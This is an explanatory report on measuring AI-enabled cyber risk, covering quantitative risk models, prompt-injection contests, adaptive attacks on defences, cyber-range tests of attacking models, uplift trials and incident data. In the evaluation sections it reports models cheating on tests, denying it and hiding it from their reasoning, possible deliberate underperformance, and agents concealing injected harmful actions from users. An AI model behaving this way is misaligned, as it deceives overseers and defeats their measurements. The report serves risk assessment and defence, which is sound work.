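"Very likely" has a narrow meaning here because the six scores measure only how practical an attack is. They do not cover whether anyone will try, which is the other half of NIST's definition. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks of this kind were rare, which is one reason companies saw little risk. Their ratings show that the rarity was not due to difficulty, but the ratings do not predict whether attacks will happen.

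Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and later added defences, including extra requests for user confirmation and better detection of hidden instructions. The researchers estimated that a full set of defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of powerful computers, doctoral-level skills, inside knowledge of the assistant and up to a year of preparation. The average of the six likelihood scores then falls to 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six would move the attacks with a critical impact from medium risk back to high.

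### Splitting an attack into numbers

Quantified risk models try to express risk in money, so that a company can decide how much to spend on security and a regulator can judge how much worse a new AI model would make things. A rating of "high" is too vague for either purpose. The approach comes from nuclear engineering, where the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a possible disaster down into smaller failures and gave each a probability. In cybersecurity the best-developed version is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which combines how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs.

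The following figures are invented. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack four companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes £2m of harm. The expected harm is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × £2m = £20m a year. Then the groups start using an AI model, which lets each group attack 12 companies a year and succeed 8% of the time.

| Case | Attempts per group | Success rate | Expected harm a year |
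|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 5% | £20m |
| More attempts only | 12 | 5% | £60m |
| Higher success rate only | 4 | 8% | £32m |
| Both | 12 | 8% | £96m |

The extra attempts affect the result most, because the model multiplies its inputs and the number of attempts changes by the largest proportion. Attempts triple, while the success rate rises by 60%.

Uncertainty about the harm can matter more than either change. If each success could cause between £500,000 and £8m of harm, the expected harm could be anywhere from £24m to £384m, a sixteenfold range, whereas AI raised it less than fivefold. The company might learn more from a better estimate of what a break-in costs than from another test of the AI model.

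The success rate can be split further into the probability of each step. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into the network, then a 40% chance of gaining administrator access, then a 25% chance of doing damage before anyone notices. These multiply to the 5% in the example. If AI raises only the last figure, from 25% to 40%, the overall rate becomes 8%. Assessors have to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded, because an attacker who has already got past good defences is probably more skilled than average.

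### Filling in the estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models. The attackers they cover range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to a state that spies on another government. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. The attack steps come from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

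As a baseline, the researchers estimated how much harm attackers would cause without real help from AI, mostly using records a few years old. To connect an AI model's test results to real attacks, they used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked cybersecurity experts how a model's ability to complete a particular task would change an attacker's chance of getting through a particular step of an attack.

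Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. This version of the Delphi method is slow, because each expert had to give up to 50 such answers for a single model of ransomware attacks on small companies.

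A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the answers. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The results of many runs formed a distribution that showed the average harm and how unsure the experts were. Each run used only one expert's ranges because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others.

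With the best AI available in October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models, most of all for the amateurs' fraudulent emails. No single input explained the increases. Unlike in the invented example above, the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any model. The estimates accounted for the greater risk of arrest and the extra equipment that come with more attacks. Expected harm was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in both sets. AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025, so the hypothetical case may now be the more relevant one.

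Human experts supplied the estimates for only the small-company model. For the other eight, the researchers had the AI Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. On the small-company model, the AI's probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm than the AI did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

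In the two models where estimated harm fell, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI's rationale was that current tools would hinder a skilled attacker. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which excluded rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which is sensible given that the figures depend on simulated experts.

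*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was a smaller trial of the method that connected one set of test results to one input. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses experts' estimates to assess power plants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the full procedure, with the aim of extending it to other dangers, including AI-assisted weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

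### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Murray and colleagues arrange their inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Unlike plain multiplication, the network lets new evidence about one node change the probabilities of the others.

In another invented example, analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is skilled enough to help attackers. If it is, 8% of attacks will succeed instead of 5%, so their estimate of the success rate is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 5% = 5.6%. The model then passes a hacking test that 90% of skilled models and 30% of unskilled ones pass. The chance that it is skilled more than doubles, to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%, but the estimated success rate rises by less than a percentage point, to about 6.3%.

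Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use such networks to set risk thresholds, the points at which a danger stops being tolerable. AI companies already publish thresholds for cyberattacks, but most describe what a model can do rather than how much harm would follow. A typical threshold is met when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to an attacker with limited skills.

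The researchers find several weaknesses in these thresholds. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" have no agreed quantitative meaning. The thresholds classify a model as above or below a line without estimating how likely harm is on either side. Many concern spectacular new attacks, although AI may do more damage by improving common ones. Companies also often leave unclear whether they mean a model used by a novice or by an expert.

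Risk estimates also depend on the comparison used. Companies often compare a new model with existing AI instead of with a world without AI. If each of five successive models raised the risk by 20% over the last, no single increase would look alarming, but the total risk would be about two and a half times its starting level.

A few thresholds do contain numbers. The AI company Magic set its limit at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework would have counted a model as high-risk if it made people more than twice as fast at cyberattack tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

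They propose breaking a threshold into measurable parts. Their example is a threshold for AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. They narrow it to phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, and divide it into four elements: how realistic the messages are, how well they fit the victim, how much of the work is automated and how many messages go out. Each element becomes one or more nodes with a small set of possible states. A node for the number of attacks, for instance, could have four levels, whose probabilities depend on which AI tools criminals can get and how well email filters work.

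Some of the evidence for these nodes is strong. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked a link in phishing messages that AI had researched and written automatically, about the same as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. Other evidence is harder to interpret. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. But the first two years of that period came before ChatGPT, so a network built on the assumption that AI caused the whole increase would exaggerate AI's effect.

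Where there are few records, the researchers would start with experts' opinions and weight each one as if it were a small set of data. An expert's estimate of 30%, given a weight of ten cases, counts as three successes in ten. If 40 real cases later include 20 successes, the combined estimate becomes 23 out of 50, or 46%. The opinion matters less as records accumulate.

The network also has to be tested, which is difficult when nobody has data on intolerable harm. Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts check whether important causes are missing, and that analysts compare the network's results with those of exercises in which testers play the attacker. The most demanding test is to give the network only the information available before a real attack and see whether it predicts that attack.

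### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that these models rely on poor data. Criminals do not publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and security firms have a commercial reason to exaggerate threats. Murray and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that experts who give exact figures can see where they disagree, whereas two people who both write "high" may not realise that they mean different things. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers have used Bayesian networks for ship collisions and chemical accidents, where records are also scarce. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because attackers, unlike ships, can study a model and change their behaviour to defeat it.

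The experts disagree, sometimes widely, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulation preserves this disagreement by mixing their answers instead of forcing them to agree, but it can't correct a bad answer. One expert estimated that AI would reduce an input to a third of its baseline value, apparently without having noticed the baseline. Some experts whose views were far from everyone else's gave wider ranges, but others were as confident as the rest. With only nine experts, one confident outlier can noticeably shift the average.

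Attackers and defenders also adapt. The criminal group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files, but now it often only steals them, so a model that treats encryption as a necessary step would miss many of its attacks. Murray and colleagues say analysts must keep revising their models and retire old ones. They left out improvements in defence because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but they say others can add these improvements. They also assume that attackers can get round an AI model's safeguards. Both choices raise the estimates. Jackson and colleagues warn that analysts have to revise a network's structure as well as its numbers, and that this takes considerable resources.

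Entirely new attacks are harder to forecast. If nobody has tried a kind of attack, its baseline is zero, and multiplying zero still gives zero. Analysts would have to invent a starting figure, and Murray and colleagues concede that unforeseen threats need a different method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, similarly argues that the older tools FAIR, CVSS and STRIDE assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and don't allow for an AI system that attacks on its own. The paper finds no consensus on which methods are the state of the art.

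An average can also hide the outcome people fear most. A 1% yearly chance of a £2bn disaster has an expected cost of £20m a year, the same as the ten ordinary break-ins in the example without AI. A company can budget for the break-ins, but the disaster might bankrupt it. Murray and colleagues agree that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of a loss above a given size, and that models should estimate extreme losses separately.

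Even a perfect estimate of risk would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues consider this a question for society rather than statistics, and note that most of the people who would suffer from AI-enabled attacks do not decide whether to release the models.

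## Controlled tests of attacks on AI and attacks by AI

Many of the numbers in the risk models were experts' guesses. Controlled tests can replace some of them with measurements, because a tester can repeat an attack many times and count how often it works. In some tests, people attack an AI system to find out how well it resists. In others, an AI model attacks computers the testers have set up, which gives an idea of how much the model could help a criminal.

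### Prompt injection contests

The largest tests of prompt injection are public contests with prize money. The AI security company Gray Swan AI ran one in March and April 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and rules for the agent to follow. In one, the attacker tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. AI systems judged the entries, and human experts handled appeals.

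More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Attackers who typed their instructions straight into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who hid them in material the agent would read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was widest when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, with success rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones. The supermarket chain is exposed to hidden instructions because its agent acts on suppliers' emails.

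Success rates like these depend on what the researchers count. The 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts, but the researchers calculated an overall success rate of 12.7% for the contest because they divided by sessions, each of which could contain several attempts.

They then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single try broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, most models failed in nearly all of the scenarios. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the results apply to attackers who can copy other people's successes. Someone starting from nothing would need more tries.

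*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with a harder task. An attack succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting someone's email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios an AI judge also scored how well the answer concealed it.

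The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more. The rates look lower than in the 2025 contest, but the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly because the contests differed in the need for concealment and the way of counting.

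Even 0.5% is a high rate for an agent that reads thousands of messages. If every malicious email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 200 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, 20 emails would give an 83% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since every attack failed in some scenarios and attacks worked repeatedly in others, so these figures only illustrate how quickly repeated attempts raise the chance of a success.

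Unlike a stranger writing to the supermarket chain, the contestants could also read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt a follow-up to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models were in the contest, although the organisers hid the models' names from contestants.

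An attack that works on one model can also work on others. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template needed only minor changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company that buys agents from two developers so that one can catch the other's mistakes may therefore get less protection than it expects.

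### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A defence can block every attack on the list and still fail against someone who studies how it works and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

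Two of the defences changed the text around the untrusted material. One marked which parts of the input to trust, and the other repeated the user's request at the end so that the model would still follow it. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks succeeded, but more than 95% did when an automated search tailored the attacks to each defence. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 people, who found a successful attack in every scenario.

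Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some methods, access to the model's internals. They wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, and did not try to measure the cost. A 90% success rate in their tests is therefore a good reason to distrust a defence, but it does not reliably estimate how often ordinary criminals would get through.

Checks outside the model have worked better than defences that rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that learned from the model's responses over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all the secrets they had been told to keep within ten rounds, and Claude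 Sonnet 4.6 took longer but leaked them too. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

Such a filter works well when the owner knows what must stay secret, such as a password. The supermarket chain has a harder problem, because a setting that spoils ice cream may be right for milk. Even the fixed limit in the freezer controller would let smaller mistakes through.

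### Testing AI as the attacker

The simplest way to test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks is to ask it hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, a technique AISI describes as common and quick. But a model may correctly explain how an attack works without being able to carry it out.

Capture-the-flag puzzles test hacking skill. The tester hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and find it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) calls these puzzles the de facto standard for testing AI agents. They are easy to score because the model either submits the right flag or doesn't. Other testers can also repeat them under the same conditions.

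AISI has 96 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. It uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. The model attempts each puzzle several times, and its score is the average success rate. Because there are only eight expert puzzles, one unusually easy or hard puzzle can noticeably change the expert score.

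AISI also converts the results into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, under AISI's standard conditions. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two models released in April did much better than either trend predicted.

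The time horizon is approximate, partly because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Models also fail some tasks that take people minutes and easily complete some that take hours. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could not measure the upper limit of its abilities.

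A puzzle usually tests only one of the many skills a real intruder has to combine, so testers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses arranged so that each step of an attack leads to the next. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers record how many steps a model completes and how often it finishes the whole attack. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

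A cyber range is easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The designers have made sure that the attack can be completed, which is not always true at a real company. Nobody is defending the network, and the model loses no points for setting off alarms that would alert a real security team.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

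In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI tested it with puzzles and ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

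The three successes show that the model could complete the attack without human help, which nobody had seen before. But with only ten attempts, they are a weak guide to how reliably it could do so, since they are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the part of the range that resembles an ordinary office network. It never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack power stations or freezers. A later version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. AISI noted that a developer can improve a model substantially without releasing it under a new name. A rule that requires a test only when a new model comes out could miss such an improvement.

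Other models soon caught up. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. By July 2026, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The strongest American models were averaging 28.5 steps. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first and Claude Mythos 5 second.

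Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and completed the range once in ten attempts. It did worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. The leading models achieved the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any program, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

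Kimi K3's single success still matters because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. Once they are published, anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can reverse the release. AISI had earlier found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An assessor can use this gap as a rough guide to how long defenders have before a new ability reaches people whom no company can monitor or ban. However, the gap depends on the test, and AISI regards results from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its puzzles.

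The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges using real software and devices in current use. Nobody had planted a weakness or prepared a route of attack, so the model sometimes had to find a previously unknown flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
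|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's predictions of how difficult each challenge would be were only partly right. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The total number of challenges solved is therefore more informative than the difficulty level a model reached, except that neither model solved any challenges in the top group.

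The flaws GPT-6 Astra found included one in a widely used database program, which would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but the testers had switched off a protective layer that users normally have, so a real attacker would have needed an additional flaw to get through. Reporting a test only as a percentage can easily leave out such details.

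### Defended networks

The next test to build is a range with defenders. AISI is working on networks with active monitoring, software that detects intruders, and people or programs that respond during an attack. Scoring will also need to change, because today's scoring would rank a model that reaches the last step after setting off 50 alarms above one that reaches step 20 undetected, even though the first has done worse.

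No published AISI test shows how Mythos Preview performs against an actively defended network. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write that the model struggled to penetrate a hardened, actively defended environment, and attribute this finding to AISI's testing. AISI's own account describes no such environment. AISI concluded only that it could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because its ranges had no defenders. The difference matters for threat assessment because a failed attack would be more reassuring than the absence of a test.

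Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems whose owners have closed off as many ways in as they can. The model scored 100% in exercises on attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but only 52% in separate exercises on avoiding detection, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If that pattern holds, the newest models have become much better at breaking in than at going unnoticed, and monitoring is more useful to defenders than the range results suggest.

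AISI has also had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, with the same defences and detection systems as the real one. Every model found some worth fixing. AISI did this to improve the platform, not to rank the models, so the exercise is better evidence that AI can help defenders than that it can defeat them.

### Trials of people with and without AI

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps a person, which can't be determined from the model's score when it works alone. Some participants attempt a set of tasks with AI and others without it, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Testers can compare how many tasks each group completes, how long it takes or how far it gets. Ideally, participants are assigned to the groups at random, so that the groups are otherwise alike.

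The research organisation RAND ran such a study with novices and people with technical backgrounds. In its *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Participants mostly struggled even with AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

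Average completion time can also mislead, because it counts only the people who finish. If AI helps ten weak participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have given up, the AI group's average time gets worse even though more people succeeded. The share who finish is a better measure for novices, since the main worry is that AI will let people carry out attacks they could not otherwise manage.

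Refusals also reduced the effect. The model refused to answer half of the participants with AI at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The study therefore measured the help a model gives with its safeguards on. An attacker who uses an open model or knows how to bypass the safeguards might gain more.

RAND's conclusions changed within about a year. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, judged that the AI available in April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without expertise. They compared AI agents with humans instead of repeating the trial with two groups. This measures uplift less directly, but that matters less as agents improve, because if an agent can carry out an attack alone, a novice only needs to find one that won't refuse.

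Contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event on the training site Hack The Box, in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted up to 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the others. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits the idea that AI helps weaker attackers most. But the teams were not randomly assigned, and people who set up an AI agent for a hacking contest may be keener or more experienced than those who don't, so they might have done better anyway.

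### What changes a score

The same model can get very different results depending on how testers set up the test, including whether they leave its safeguards on. To measure the most the American models could do, CAISI and AISI switched off their safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3. The public versions have safeguards on, so an ordinary user would get less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so its result is closer to what a member of the public could obtain. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's puzzles, but the testers got past this by asking again.

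Testers usually limit the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that a model can read and write, and this limit has a surprisingly large effect on results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The limit mostly affects long tasks, because an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A model that fails a long task may therefore have only run out of tokens.

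The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, and for models from the past year AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI keeps the smaller budget for its long-running comparison because, with no limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

Larger token budgets are not very expensive for an attacker. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. The article recommends measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run on a cyber range costs $85, as it did with Opus 4.6, and three in ten runs succeed, each success costs about $283. A threat assessor can compare that figure with what a criminal would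 expect to earn, which is harder with a success rate alone.

The software around a model can also raise its score by letting it run commands, keep notes and recover from mistakes. AISI uses simple software to measure time horizons, so that results stay comparable, and acknowledges that better software would lengthen them. In its tests with larger budgets, it added a tool that condenses the history of a long attack so the model can keep track of it.

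Expert help is harder to standardise. A specialist can improve a model's results by adjusting its instructions or noticing when it is wasting time. AISI made no special effort of this kind for the open models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. But a test on a range already includes a good deal of human help, because experts have chosen the target, given the model access to the network and told it what to do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* points out that tests of AI working alone show little about what people and AI can do together. A person may correct the model's errors, or trust it too much and waste hours on a conclusion it has invented.

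Leaked tasks, by contrast, can inflate scores, because a model may have read the solutions in training or may look them up online during the test. ExploitBench is public and uses flaws discovered since 2023, so some models could have read about them in training. AISI and Irregular keep many of their tasks private for this reason. Irregular's search for unknown flaws avoids the problem because nobody has published the answers.

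AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the software that ran the test instead of the intended target. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because the AI monitor AISI used to find the attempts may have missed some.

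When asked about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI's staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing a result, and as far as they know, cheating has not inflated any of their published scores. Cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

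Cheating spoils a tester's measurement of the skill that the puzzle was designed for, but a threat assessor may see it differently, because a real intruder has no rules to follow and would welcome an agent that found an unexpected way in. Cutting a test off from the internet prevents some cheating, as well as accidents like those in which AISI and Anthropic found that models had acted against real organisations, but it makes the test less like a real attack.

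A model might also do badly on purpose, for example because it recognises a test and expects a poor score to have better consequences. In late 2025, AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting this. A larger budget or more careful checking can reduce most of the other problems on the attacking side, but a tester who gives a deliberately failing model more time and better tools may still get a low score and wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill.

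### Whether scores predict real attacks

People who make and use these tests disagree about how much they reveal about the outside world. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. Irregular went further and judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. That judgment is reasonable, given that the model found unknown flaws in software that people use.

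A test range with no defenders may be fairly realistic for poorly protected targets. Many organisations have no security team watching their networks overnight, and the low-skilled attacker in GAO's example from February 2026 used stolen passwords on poorly protected devices. Such a range is not realistic for a large bank, and AISI accepts that its results leave open whether attacks would succeed against well-defended targets.

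A more serious objection is that puzzles don't measure whether anyone will try to attack. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes research that found little adoption of AI in online cybercrime communities. The researchers were more worried about companies adopting poorly secured AI agents than about criminals using AI to attack, although they saw early signs that some criminals were learning to manipulate mainstream chatbots. In November, the NCSC reported a rise in attacks with AI agents, which suggests that criminals' habits may now be changing.

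In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. It based this on a literature review, interviews with officials, academics and companies, and a meeting of experts over several days. GAO lists the problem among the difficulties facing defenders, because a hospital buying an AI security tool has no agreed way to compare products. One of its policy options is to expand the environments available for testing AI.

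The lack of agreed criteria makes it just as hard to compare attackers. Mythos Preview scored 73% on AISI's expert puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of Irregular's challenges. Irregular's test was much harder, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, is weaker. Even "solved The Last Ones" can mean that a model succeeded in one out of ten attempts or in seven out of ten.

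Some scores remain meaningful despite GAO's finding. Comparisons within one test, with the same budget and tools, are much more reliable than comparisons between tests, and they consistently show rapid improvement. They don't show how success at puzzles translates into successful break-ins, so Murray and colleagues had to ask experts to guess this for their risk models. A better estimate would require testers to record how models scored on release and then check which of those models attackers used, how often and with what success. AISI plans to do part of this by tracking how well AI finds flaws and breaks into real systems in authorised tests.

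## Recorded attacks and what incident data show

An assessor needs records of real attacks because tests measure only what attackers could do with an AI model. These records come mainly from security agencies, regulators, AI developers and security firms.

According to ITPro, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. An agency's case files can contain details that a victim would never publish, but they omit victims who don't contact the agency.

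Some regulators require companies to report breaches. In Japan, a company must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. Compulsory reports are better for counting incidents because they include small and embarrassing cases. However, they cover only the incidents the law specifies, so a rule about personal data leaks would miss an attack that only spoiled the food in a freezer.

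AI developers can see what attackers ask their models to do, including in the parts of an attack that fail. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks, which it found through automated checks and staff investigations. A developer can't see attacks made without its model, and it may not notice some that use it.

Security firms often have the best technical evidence because they examine their customers' computers after a break-in. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on observations from more than 625,000 organisations. Those customers are not a random sample, and Sophos sells protection against the attacks it describes.

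### How ENISA compiles its reports

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, combines information from all these kinds of sources, most of it public. Its *Cybersecurity Threat Landscape Methodology* (2025) divides the work into six steps: direction, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback.

In the direction step, staff decide who will read the report and what those readers should learn from it. They then break a broad question, such as which threats EU countries face, into questions they can answer for each incident. These include which countries and sectors the incident affected, how the attackers carried it out, what they wanted and how much harm they did.

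Next, analysts plan where to look. To find out which ransomware is most common in Europe, for example, they check the websites where criminal gangs list their victims, along with ENISA's own records and contacts. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) They grade each source from A, completely reliable, to F, impossible to judge, and each piece of information from 1, confirmed by other sources, to 6, impossible to judge. A claim from an unreliable source that other sources have confirmed would get E1. Analysts also rate how much an incident matters to the EU, and use the ratings to decide which incidents to keep.

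Analysts make the incidents comparable by translating reports, linking related ones, and describing the attackers' methods in the terms of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They also add context, such as political events that might explain an attack. ENISA warns that analysts who collect only English reports may miss incidents described in other languages.

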